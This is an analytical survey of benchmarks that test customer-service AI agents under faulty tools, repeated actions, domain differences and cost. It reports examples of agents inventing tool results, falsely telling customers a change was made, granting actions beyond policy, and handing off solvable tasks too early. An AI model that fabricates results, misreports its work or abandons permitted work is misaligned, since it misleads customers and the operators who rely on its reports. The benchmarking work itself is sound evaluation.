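Agents gave the correct answer 18.5 points more often after an open refusal than after partial data. This is close to RITE's gap of 21 points between explicit failures and silent errors, although the tasks and models differ.

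"Fabricated" overstates the fault in some of these answers. In one case, the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up correctly but assumed they were complete, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An instruction never to invent data was unlikely to prevent this kind of mistake. It reduced false answers after most explicit errors, but after partial data they went from 38% to 40%. Letting the agent reason in writing before acting helped more. Without written reasoning, the overall share of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

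Gurram found that agents working with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and a shop sometimes invented results, reporting what a tool had returned when no tool had run. This happened in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The test software was largely the cause. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer without making the call. A company can prevent most such cases by having its software run the call before it accepts an answer.

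## Faults injected across retail, airline and telecom: Bench2Robust

RITE places one false value in a finished history, but in a working shop any tool call can fail at any time, and in different ways. Bench2Robust, a program from Amazon, simulates such failures by intercepting the replies from an agent's tools and corrupting some of them. *Retry, Switch, or Abstain?* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds it to τ²-Bench and other existing tests, so that agents face the same faults in retail, airline and telecom tasks.

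### Nine kinds of fault

For each tool call, the program lets the correct reply through with a probability of 0.60. Otherwise it picks one of nine faults. In the lamp shop, they could look like this:

| Fault | Chance per call | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6% | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds |
| Rate limit | 5% | A message that there were too many requests |
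| Server error | 5% | A message that the server has failed |
| Malformed response | 4% | Garbled text instead of the order |
| Authorization error | 3% | A message that access is forbidden |
| Schema drift | 3% | A message that a required field is missing |
| Partial data | 5% | An empty list of lamps |
| Stale data | 4% | The status "pending" for a delivered order |
| Factual error | 5% | A price of $158.63 instead of $137.94 |

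Explicit failures affect 26% of calls, and silent errors (partial data, stale data and factual errors) affect another 14%. A silent error can easily ruin a task. For example, an agent that reads an incorrect "pending" status will refuse to exchange Kovacs's lamp.

These rates are a stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. The lamp exchange takes five calls, and the chance that all five return correct replies at the first attempt is 8% (0.6⁵). To keep tasks solvable, the program injects at most five random faults per conversation and never more than two in a row on the same tool. An agent that notices a failed call can therefore always get a correct reply within two retries. But it will often miss silent errors, and there is about an even chance that at least one of the first five replies contains a silent error.

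### Retry, switch or stop

Random faults alone are a poor test of an agent's judgment. If an order look-up times out and the agent retries, the second call works 60% of the time, so the outcome depends on luck as well as on the decision to retry. An agent that retries every failed call will also look robust, because every random fault soon passes.

Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what kind of recovery a conversation requires:

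| Scenario | What the program does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Injects random faults only | Repeat the call |
| Switch | Also blocks one of two equivalent tools for the whole conversation | Use the other tool |
| Stop | Blocks every path to completing the task | Hand the case to a human |

A blocked tool fails every time the agent calls it. Chen and colleagues added five retail tools that reach the same data in another way, so the agent can switch to one of them. For example, if the look-up by order number is blocked, the agent can fetch all of the customer's orders at once.

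The published success rates measure how well agents retry and switch, but they do not cover the stop scenario. τ²-Bench counts only completed tasks as successes, so an agent that correctly handed an impossible case to a human would still fail. Chen and colleagues used the stop scenario only to train a model.

Bench2Robust looks most closely at Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model from 2025 that often stops too early. On 402 retail tasks, its success rate fell from 64.3% with working tools to 20.1% with faulty ones. In one run, a customer wanted an address change, an exchange and a cancellation. The agent completed the first two, but when an order look-up returned an error, it transferred the customer to a human without trying again. In another run, it gave up after its first tool call returned garbled text.

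The averages fit this pattern. Recovering from a fault takes extra calls, but the agent used fewer steps per task with faulty tools (10.3) than with working ones (11.9). Reducing the maximum number of faults from five to three, with no two in a row, raised its success rate only from 21.6% to 23.9%, so the first few faults must cause most of the drop in success.

This also helps explain why silent errors did less harm than explicit failures, the opposite of RITE's result. Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 21–34% of tasks after silent errors, but 6–15% after the various explicit failures. A silent error gave the model no reason to give up. The grading is also more lenient than RITE's, because τ²-Bench mainly checks the final records.

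Chen and colleagues raised the agent's success rate with faulty tools from 20.1% to 36.9%, without any training, by giving it written advice: a list of alternative tools, a few rules, such as retrying before giving up, and statistics on how often earlier runs had recovered from each fault. Most of the benefit came from the list and the rules, which raised success from 23.2% to 33.7% on a larger set of retail tasks. The statistics alone raised it to 24.9%. The advice made little difference after stale data, and success after factual errors fell by 4.6 points.

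Switching tools remained difficult even with this advice. The agent completed 50.0% of the tasks in which retrying was enough, but only 16.8% of those in which it ran into a blocked tool. In 74.3% of the blocked-tool tasks, it handed the customer to a human although it still had a usable tool.

### Seven models on ten task sets

Chen and colleagues then compared seven models: four versions of Qwen3 (including Qwen3-4B-Thinking), DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. The ten task sets are the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, three sets each from the larger collections Retail-3I and Airline-3I, and one set from BFCL, a general test of tool calls. The 3I sets contain ordinary, ambiguous and changing customer requests.

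Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points.

A high success rate with working tools did not guarantee a small drop when faults were injected. On the τ²-Bench retail tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest success rate with working tools and lost the least. GLM-4.7 had the second-highest but lost 30.7 points, about twice as many as Qwen3-235B (15.8).

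On telecom, a small loss under injected faults does not necessarily indicate robustness, because a model that already fails most tasks has few points to lose. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only 1.8 points, or two of the 114 tasks, but it had completed just 21.1% when the tools worked. The best models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, lost 20–21 points after completing 89–91% of the tasks with working tools.

### Do rankings carry over?

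The same data can help answer whether the best models in one domain are also the best in another when tools fail. Chen and colleagues do not report rank correlations, so the following figures are a separate calculation from their published success rates. For faulty retail and faulty telecom, the squared differences between the models' ranks add up to 14, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (7 × 48) = 0.75

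The three main comparisons on τ²-Bench tasks are:

| Rankings compared | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation | Chance of a correlation this strong if the rankings were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail with working tools and with faulty tools | 12 | 0.79 | 5% |
| Faulty retail and faulty telecom | 14 | 0.75 | 7% |
| Faulty retail and faulty airline | 50 | 0.11 | 84% |

A correlation is usually considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With seven models, this requires a correlation of at least 0.786. The retail comparison just reaches this threshold, and the comparison with telecom just misses it. Swapping two neighboring models in one ranking could account for the difference, so it is weak evidence that one correlation is real and the other is due to chance.

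The airline result is weak evidence that rankings don't carry over, because it comes from only 50 tasks. A success rate of 50% on that many tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, enough to reorder several models. Some of the tasks may also have had wrong answer keys.

Rankings agree more closely on the larger 3I collections, where the rank correlations between faulty Retail-3I and faulty Airline-3I are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96 for the three kinds of request. The low correlation on the 50 airline tasks may therefore be noise. But the two 3I collections share a design, which could make their rankings more alike than those of two unrelated businesses.

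Even the high correlations do not show that robustness carries over from one domain to another. The seven models range from 4 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, so some would probably outperform others in any domain, with or without faults. A better test would compare how many points each model loses to faults in each domain. For example, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, the two models with the best telecom scores, lost about the same number of points on telecom, but on retail GLM-4.7 lost roughly 15 points more, and possibly more than that.

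### Are models that reason more robust?

A larger comparison, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about ability and robustness. It tested 24 models on τ²-Bench and other tasks, using a language model to disturb either the customer's messages or the tools' results. The researchers refined that model's instructions to cause as much trouble as possible for OpenAI's o3 while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions for every agent. The disturbances lowered average accuracy by 20.8%.

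Wang and colleagues measured robustness as the relative change in a model's score and concluded that it was not closely related to reasoning ability. In most settings, models that reason in writing before they answer were less robust than models that don't. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models tend to treat false information as meaningful and build elaborate explanations around it.

However, their own τ²-Bench scores don't show this for tool faults. The following table divides each model's success rate with tool faults by its rate without them:

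| Model | Share of success kept, without reasoning | Share kept, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 78% |
| GLM-4.6 | 65% | 75% |
| GLM-4.5 | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 64% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 53% |

Six of the eight models kept a larger share of their success under faults with reasoning than without. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues used only a quarter of the τ²-Bench tasks, but they don't suggest that reasoning makes agents more fragile in customer service. Across all models and settings, agents that succeeded more often without faults also tended to keep a larger share of their success under faults (correlation about 0.5).

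The conclusion fits the study's search questions better, where Qwen3-Max kept 77% of its score without reasoning and 67% with it. Whether reasoning helps may therefore depend on the task.

Larger models do not always cope better with faulty tools either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compared two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. With faulty tools, the larger model kept no larger a share of its score than the smaller one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%). The comparison covered only two models and 25 tasks, so it is not evidence of a general rule about model size.

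### Why the Princeton tests found almost no loss

Chen and colleagues found large losses almost everywhere, while nearly all the Princeton fault scores were close to 1. The choice of airline tasks doesn't explain the difference, because Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists fault scores from 0.86 to 1.00 on the full set of 50 tasks.

Better models don't explain the difference either. The Princeton group tested stronger models than Chen and colleagues did, but even Claude 3 Haiku got a perfect score. GPT-5.2 allows a more direct comparison. Under tool faults, it kept all of its success in the Princeton tests but 75% in AgentNoiseBench. It kept 89% both with reworded requests in the Princeton tests and with disturbed customer messages in AgentNoiseBench.

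The most likely explanation is how often the agent sees a fault. Because of the built-in retries in the Princeton tests, a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls, compared with up to 40% in Bench2Robust. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking at lower fault rates on retail tasks:

| Calls with a fault | Success rate | Share of fault-free success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 1.00 |
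| 5% | 53.2% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 49.0% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 35.3% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 21.6% | 0.34 |

The last column uses the same calculation as the Princeton fault score. If losses shrink in proportion to the fault rate below 5%, this model would score about 0.93 when 2% of calls have a fault. Even a small model that often gives up after an error would then seem almost unaffected by faults.

The kinds of fault probably matter too, since about a third of the faults in Bench2Robust are silent, while nine in ten of Princeton's are explicit. The scoring method matters less. Chen and colleagues report losses in percentage points, and a fall from 90% to 70% sounds worse as "20 points" than as a fault score of 0.78. But 0.78 would still be lower than any of the Princeton scores.

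Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures well yet remain sensitive to rewording. However, every perturbed conversation in their test included reworded requests, while only a few included tool faults, so the contrast may reflect the test's design more than the models' abilities. They acknowledge that their faults cover only a small part of what can go wrong in real use.

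### When a retry repeats the action

Bench2Robust makes recovery easier than it often is in practice. Its random faults pass after at most two failed calls, while many real faults last until someone repairs them, and an agent that can only retry cannot recover from those. Iannillo and colleagues collected reports of tool failures from 1,774 public software projects, and 91% of the failures in the resulting fault mix were permanent. That share is probably higher than in everyday use, because people rarely file a report about a timeout that has already passed.

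Bench2Robust makes a more serious simplification for write calls, because a call that returns an explicit failure never changes the records and the agent can safely try again. A real refund that times out, like the lamp exchange, may have gone through anyway. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate this. In their written advice, they tell the agent to retry a failed tool at least once, which is sound in their test but could be expensive elsewhere.

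Xu showed in November 2026 that how often retries repeat an action depends on the software around the agent. Xu recorded 96 tool requests written by two language models and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries them out. In some trials, Xu crashed the software just after the action took place, and in others Xu delivered the same request twice. A separate log recorded what happened.

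In 200 such trials, each of three simple versions repeated the action 117 times. The most complete version never repeated it, because it gave every action a fixed identifier and the receiving system would not carry out an action with the same identifier twice. This property, where repeating a request has no further effect, is called idempotency.

In a follow-up test, the action succeeded but the reply was lost or delayed. The simple versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. They repeated every new alert and every ticket update, but none of the changes to a case's status, because the receiving system checked the current status first. The check on the order's status in the lamp shop prevents a second exchange in the same way. Not every repetition does harm, since updating a ticket twice may leave it with the same content.

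Besides avoiding duplicates, an agent needs to know whether its action went through. Xu also tested a version that kept the identifiers but did not check the receiving system after a crash. It never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. An agent in this position could not tell Kovacs whether her refund was on its way. The complete version checked the receiving system and resolved all 100 cases.

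With this protection, the complete version handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. When Xu made it fail to save its own evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The trials also reused only 24 invented cases, and no model made decisions while they ran, so they show what the software can prevent but not what an agent would choose to do.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested that choice. After a timeout, an agent might look up the refund and find nothing. This seems to prove that the refund failed, but it fits three situations:

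| What happened to the refund | Retry with the original identifier | Retry with a new identifier |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | One refund | One refund |
| It is still being processed | One refund | Two refunds |
| It went through, but the look-up is out of date | One refund | Two refunds |

Rereading the record, as the agent in the lamp shop can, is therefore conclusive only if the record is current and the first request is no longer running. Retrying with the original identifier is safe in all three situations if the receiving system honors that identifier. Liu and colleagues count a retry with a new identifier as a mistake even when it does no damage, because the agent could not have known it was safe.

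Liu and colleagues tested the models on software development tasks, not refunds, and their instructions explained the rules for identifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original identifier in all 40 decisions in every condition. GPT-5.6 Luna did too until the prompt included a second, invalid identifier. With the label "Alternative key string", Luna still chose correctly 39 times. With the label "Candidate recovery key", it chose correctly only 10 times, retried with the invalid identifier 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. The misleading label makes this a harsh test, but real tool descriptions can be misleading too.

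Perfect single decisions do not ensure safe behavior over a longer task. Liu and colleagues cite *Limbo*, a 2026 study by Li in which agents worked over several turns and some requests took effect late. GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 65% of these cases, and the much newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%. None of the 432 repeated requests that kept the original identifier caused a duplicate. A shop can therefore avoid much of the risk by having its software attach the identifier, as in Xu's experiment, so that the agent doesn't have to remember it.

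## Model rankings across five kinds of business: Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox, which Microsoft released in August 2026, compares model rankings across domains using working tools, whereas Bench2Robust used faulty ones. Its 507 tasks come from five fictional businesses: an online shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, the internal IT help desk of a neobank (a bank without branches) and the IT and HR help desk of a consulting firm.

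Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates its grading with the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the right resolution. As in τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the correct one, so a duplicate ticket also fails the run. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's reply. In this task, it checks whether the agent said that the quiet room was subject to availability.

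Each model attempts every task twenty times, and each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer and reveals most facts only when the agent asks for them.

### Is retail easier because models know it better?

Microsoft's first results covered twelve models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, later added newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. These are the success rates, in percent, of the fourteen models in their comparison of domains:

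| Model | Retail | Booking | Neobank | Consulting | Insurance | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.71 | 49.95 | 70.62 | 66.19 | 65.80 | 66.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.33 | 68.12 | 65.34 | 54.60 | 62.65 | 65.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.65 | 60.34 | 59.09 | 57.52 | 65.30 | 61.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.35 | 58.94 | 56.39 | 54.31 | 54.40 | 59.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.73 | 55.87 | 60.87 | 56.83 | 46.55 | 58.31 |
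| Kimi-K3 | 82.24 | 61.83 | 41.35 | 51.63 | 50.80 | 57.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.03 | 53.41 | 47.88 | 45.69 | 47.85 | 51.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.21 | 43.13 | 44.86 | 31.04 | 29.65 | 43.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.67 | 35.43 | 13.27 | 34.06 | 25.70 | 33.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.62 | 21.11 | 35.67 | 27.82 | 8.30 | 32.09 |
| o3-pro | 37.70 | 17.31 | 24.28 | 14.60 | 2.95 | 19.31 |
| Grok-4.3 | 43.93 | 15.14 | 1.78 | 9.55 | 2.60 | 14.38 |
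| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.90 | 4.71 | 1.15 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 5.65 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 11.28 | 8.99 | 1.15 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 4.66 |
| Average | 58.81 | 39.59 | 37.41 | 36.21 | 33.18 | 40.92 |

All fourteen models did best on retail. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures than with those of the other businesses.

However, the retail tasks are also simpler. The shop's policy has 945 words, while the others have between 1,747 and 3,684. Retail tasks take 4.4 actions on average, the fewest of the five domains. Simplicity can't explain the whole pattern either, because models did better on booking than on insurance, even though booking has the longest policy and takes the most actions per task (8.8, compared with 4.7 for insurance).

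Researchers could test the role of familiarity by moving the retail tasks to an invented business, changing the names and vocabulary but keeping the same records, rules and number of steps. If success rates fell sharply, the likely cause would be the loss of familiarity. Researchers could also give agents written procedures, which should help less in a business the model already knows.

Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, came close to this second test. They had GPT-5.4 write step-by-step procedures based on records of earlier runs, then let it consult them on other Thinkingbox tasks. The best set of procedures, based on both successes and failures, had these effects:

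| Domain | Success without procedures | Gain with procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Neobank | 45.0% | 7.3 points |
| Retail | 51.0% | 7.1 points |
| Insurance | 57.1% | 3.7 points |
| Consulting | 47.5% | 0.7 points |
| Booking | 44.0% | 0.2 points |

Retail gained about as much as neobank support, which counts against the familiarity explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because each gain has a margin of error of about four to six points.

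GPT-5.4 also did worse on retail than on insurance in this experiment, completing 51.0% of the retail tasks and 57.1% of the insurance tasks without procedures. Li and colleagues had found it almost 14 points better on retail. Kang and colleagues ran the agent in GitHub Copilot's software and used a different model as the customer, so retail's advantage seems to depend partly on the test setup.

Training produced mixed evidence on whether the models already knew retail. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate Thinkingbox tasks, it improved by only 4 points on retail, compared with 9 to 15 points in the other domains. One would expect this from a model that already knew retail. But the smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 22 points on retail and no more than 11 in any other domain.

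### How far the retail ranking carries over

Li and colleagues don't report rank correlations, so the following figures are a separate calculation from their success rates:

| Retail compared with | All fourteen models | Seven best models overall |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Booking | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Neobank | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Consulting | 0.78 | 0.14 |

With fourteen models, chance would produce correlations this high only about once in a thousand cases. But the correlations mostly reflect the gap between strong and weak models. Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rank in the last two places in every domain.

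A company is more likely to choose among the strongest models, and the retail ranking is a poor guide for those. Selecting models by overall score lowers the correlations somewhat, because a model with a mediocre retail score makes the top seven only if it does well elsewhere. Some differences in rank also reflect score gaps too small to matter. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra are less than a point apart on retail, where their scores have standard errors of about four points.

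Other reversals are much too large to be noise. Kimi-K3 leads on retail but ranks last of the seven models on neobank support, 29 points behind Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 leads on insurance, neobank and consulting but ranks last on booking, 18 points behind GPT-5.4.

The seven models' rankings are most similar between the two internal help desks, neobank and consulting, with a correlation of 0.82. Luck may have contributed, since this is the highest correlation among the ten pairs of domains, but the result fits the idea that rankings carry over better between similar businesses.

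The simulated customer may also affect the rankings. Li and colleagues had two models check its messages for invented or contradictory facts, and these checkers flagged 10.4% of the customer's replies to GPT-5.4 but only 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with about half of the flags they checked, so the true rates are probably lower.

### The extreme case

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.62% of attempts on retail but only 8.30% on insurance. Microsoft had published higher scores for it in August, 74.90% on retail and 14.65% on insurance, but the gap between the two domains was about 60 points in both sets of scores.

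This result may not be typical of Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation that Anthropic sells as less capable, completed 54.40% of the insurance attempts. In a separate coding test, Li and colleagues could not verify the Claude models' settings and found Opus 4.6's answers unusually repetitive. A problem with the settings could therefore have lowered its Thinkingbox scores too, although that would not easily explain why its retail score was affected so little.

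Just three models in the table completed more than half of their attempts in all five domains: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. The threshold is arbitrary, and Claude Opus 5 missed it on booking with 1,039 successes in 2,080 attempts, one short of half. Still, a company that needs one model for several departments might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 to Opus 5, because their overall success rates are nearly equal but GPT-5.4's rate in its worst domain is almost five percentage points higher than Opus 5's in its own worst domain.

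### Twenty attempts at every task

Claude Opus 5 completes 66.50% of its attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of completing a task twenty times in a row would be

0.665²⁰ = 0.0003

or about 0.03%. It would probably not complete a single one of the 507 tasks every time. In fact, it did so on 241 tasks, or 47.53%, and it never completed 106 others. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks.

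Models with similar success rates differ greatly in this respect:

| Model | Success rate | Completed every time | Completed sometimes | Never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 tasks | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Li and colleagues report that Kimi-K3's success rate falls from 57.37% to 17.60% when all twenty attempts must succeed. The second figure is an estimate that averages each task's success rate raised to the twentieth power, so a task completed in 19 of 20 attempts still counts as 0.36 of a success. Kimi-K3 completed 68 tasks (13.4%) in all twenty attempts. The 47.53% published for Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it completed every time, so the counts give a fairer comparison of the two models.

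GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate, but a company would have to use them differently. With Astra, the company could find out which requests the agent always fails and send those to employees. Kimi-K3 can complete nearly every task but is unpredictable on 408 of them, so an employee or a program would have to check its work. The company can't let Kimi-K3 retry until it succeeds, because a real shop doesn't restore its records after a wrong refund.

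Most of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never completed are solvable. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it must have completed at least 75 of those 106 at least once. The rest could include tasks with faulty answer keys, as τ-bench does.

Because failures cluster by task, repeated attempts also add little precision to a comparison of success rates. If all 10,140 of Opus 5's attempts were independent, its success rate would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues resample whole tasks and calculate a margin of about 3.7 points, only slightly smaller than the 4.1 points that a single attempt at each task would give. Researchers would need more tasks to tell Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 apart by success rate. The repeated attempts are useful for measuring how consistently each model completes the same task.

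### Failed runs that look complete

Many failed runs would pass a quick inspection. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by twelve models and counted how many met three increasingly strict signs of completion:

| Signs of completion | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent declares the task finished and asks no further question | 84.86% |
| It has also made at least one write call | 80.88% |
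| The last tool reply also contains no explicit error | 67.24% |

The database comparison found a wrong value in 77.61% of the failed runs, an unwanted extra change in 43.30% and a missing change in 25.36%. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

In one insurance task, Maria Rodriguez asks for more time to pay $210. Customers with her status are allowed two payment arrangements in twelve months, and she has already had two. The agent looks up how many she has had, grants a third and tells her that her account now shows three. Every write call works as designed, but the agent has broken the company's policy.

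In another run, the agent ignores an explicit failure. Daniel Wright, who works at the neobank, has read-only access to a program and asks for permission to make changes. The tool call fails because he already has access. The agent should remove the old permission and grant the new one, but instead it tells him it has updated his access.

Li and colleagues attribute 79.9% of failures, averaged over models, to "tool usage", meaning the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful look-up. The labeling method favors this category, so recovery may not be as dominant a problem as it seems. Each run gets only one label, and the labeling program checks for tool usage first. A run with an unsuccessful look-up and a wrong refund would therefore count as a tool-usage failure.

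Even with this method, the agent made a wrong change with no unresolved tool problem in 29.9% of failed insurance runs, compared with 3.5–10.5% in the other domains. Insurance may therefore be difficult partly because its rules are hard to apply.

The grading can be stricter than a customer would be. In one retail task, Sarah Martinez asks about the status of her ticket for a missing package. The agent finds the ticket and correctly tells her that it is open, but the run fails because the agent doesn't put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation, as the policy requires. The grading can also be too lenient. In 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent that makes the right changes still passes if it describes them incorrectly to the customer.

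### Similar totals, different strengths and costs

The software company Salesforce found similar differences between domains in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of customer relationship management, which covers a company's sales, service and customer records. The results, published in October 2026, cover sixteen models on 555 tasks in nine domains. A run passes only if it meets every condition set for the task. These conditions can concern the tool calls, their order, the final records and the reply.

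In one task, a customer pays $15.50 and should receive 155 loyalty points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completes the payment correctly. When the customer asks for further details, the agent wrongly says that it made up the result and runs the whole checkout again, leaving the customer with a second payment and 310 points. The run passes the checks on the tool calls, their order and the reply, and fails only the check on the final points balance. For the four models that Banerjee and colleagues analyzed in this way, grading only the reply would overstate the success rate by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

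Overall success rates range from 64.32% to 83.60%, but the best eight models are within three points of each other. These seven models show how much a similar total can hide:

| Model | All tasks | Retail | Customer support | Cost of all 555 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.60% | 91.6% | 63.2% | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.70% | 88.4% | 65.6% | $191.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.26% | 82.1% | 61.6% | $106.95 |
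| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.72% | 84.2% | 60.0% | $4.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.10% | 87.4% | 53.6% | $61.50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.74% | 71.6% | 68.0% | no list price |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.32% | 81.1% | 32.0% | $2.14 |

Muse Glimmer 30B ranks first of the sixteen models on customer support but second to last on retail. The rank correlation between these two domains, again calculated from the published scores, is only 0.31. It rises to 0.54 without Muse Glimmer, so this one model accounts for much of the disagreement between the two rankings.

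The sixteen models average about 82% success on retail tasks, which makes retail the seventh easiest of the nine domains. Onboarding new customers is the easiest at 90.24%, and customer support is the hardest at 56.35%. Retail's low rank suggests that familiarity with shopping doesn't give models a large general advantage, although Salesforce's retail tasks may be harder than its others.

Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole test three times. Rank correlations between the rounds' overall results ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came first each time. Its average success rate was 85.53%, and it completed 78.20% of the tasks in all three rounds. If every task were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, that second figure would have been about 63%, so its failures cluster in particular tasks.

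The leading models differ far more in cost than in success. In the first round, Claude Opus 5 completed five fewer tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash and cost almost twelve times as much. It completed eleven more than GPT-5.6 Luna at forty times the cost. These cost estimates use list prices from September 2026, including an introductory price for Gemini, and ignore discounts for text that a model has recently processed. Such discounts can be substantial for agents because they reread the conversation before every step.

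Thinkingbox shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Li and colleagues estimate that a successful attempt costs $0.475 with Claude Opus 5 and $0.131 with GPT-5.4, including the cost of failed attempts. Claude Opus 5's average success rate is about one percentage point higher, but it succeeded in all twenty attempts on 113 more tasks, so the extra cost is easier to justify for a company that needs the same request to succeed every time than for one that mainly wants a high average.

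## Counting the cost of a completed task: RideWay

Dollar costs leave out the customer's time. An agent that asks for the same address three times may cost only a few cents more than one that asks once, but it is much more annoying. The success rate doesn't capture this either, because both agents complete the task.

The same tool call can be wasteful in one conversation and a useful check in another, so counting calls is an imperfect remedy. Looking up the lamp's price a second time is unnecessary if the first price was right, but it prevents a false promise if the first price was wrong, and the agent can't know in advance which is the case.

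In September 2026, researchers at the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi published *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *RideWay* introduces a score that counts tool calls and messages to the customer as separate kinds of effort and weights each according to human judgments.

### Effort beyond a human reference

RideWay has 58 tasks in Chinese, such as booking an airport pickup or planning a trip with several stops. The agent has 18 read tools and 8 write tools, and GPT-4.1 plays the customer. A run counts as a success if at least two of three other language models judge it successful.

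A trip with several stops takes more tool calls than a direct ride, so each task has its own reference. Didi's annotators set it by doing the agent's job themselves, with the same tools and simulated customer. The reference is their median number of calls and of turns, where a turn is one message to the customer. Across tasks, it averages 7.5 calls and 9.1 turns. The annotators' counts for a task usually differed by about two, although one task took them 16, 19 and 24 calls.

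A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores

0.8838^(extra calls) × 0.7829^(extra turns)

where the extra calls and turns are those above the reference. Each extra call therefore removes about 12% of the remaining score, and each extra turn about 22%. An agent that uses fewer calls than the reference gets no bonus and can't use the savings to offset extra turns.

| Run | Extra calls | Extra turns | Score |
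|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four extra calls | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Four extra turns | 0 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 3B, ride to a McDonald's | 18 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2.6, airport pickup | 1 | 7 | 0.16 |

The last two rows are real runs. Ministral 3B guessed wrong in five searches before using the destination the customer had provided. Kimi K2.6 asked about the same address three times, although the customer had twice told it to handle the matter.

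Under this formula, an extra call for checking raises an agent's expected score only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/0.8838, or about 1.13. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time without the check would have to succeed more than 90.5% of the time with it.

This bar is probably too high for write calls. A wrong booking and a run that achieves nothing both score 0, but the wrong booking does more harm. A company should therefore want more checks before a write call than the score rewards. The penalty is also the same for a harmless look-up and an unnecessary cancellation.

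### How human comparisons set the penalties

The penalties come from 320 votes on 44 of the tasks. For each vote, an annotator read two successful runs of the same task and chose the one with fewer avoidable detours, or called it a tie. The annotators saw the full conversations and tool calls but not the models' names or the counts, and were told to ignore tone and politeness. In many pairs, one run had more calls and the other had more turns. When one run has more of both, the vote is little help in judging which matters more.

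Han and colleagues assume that a run's burden, C, is a weighted sum:

C = a × (extra calls) + b × (extra turns)

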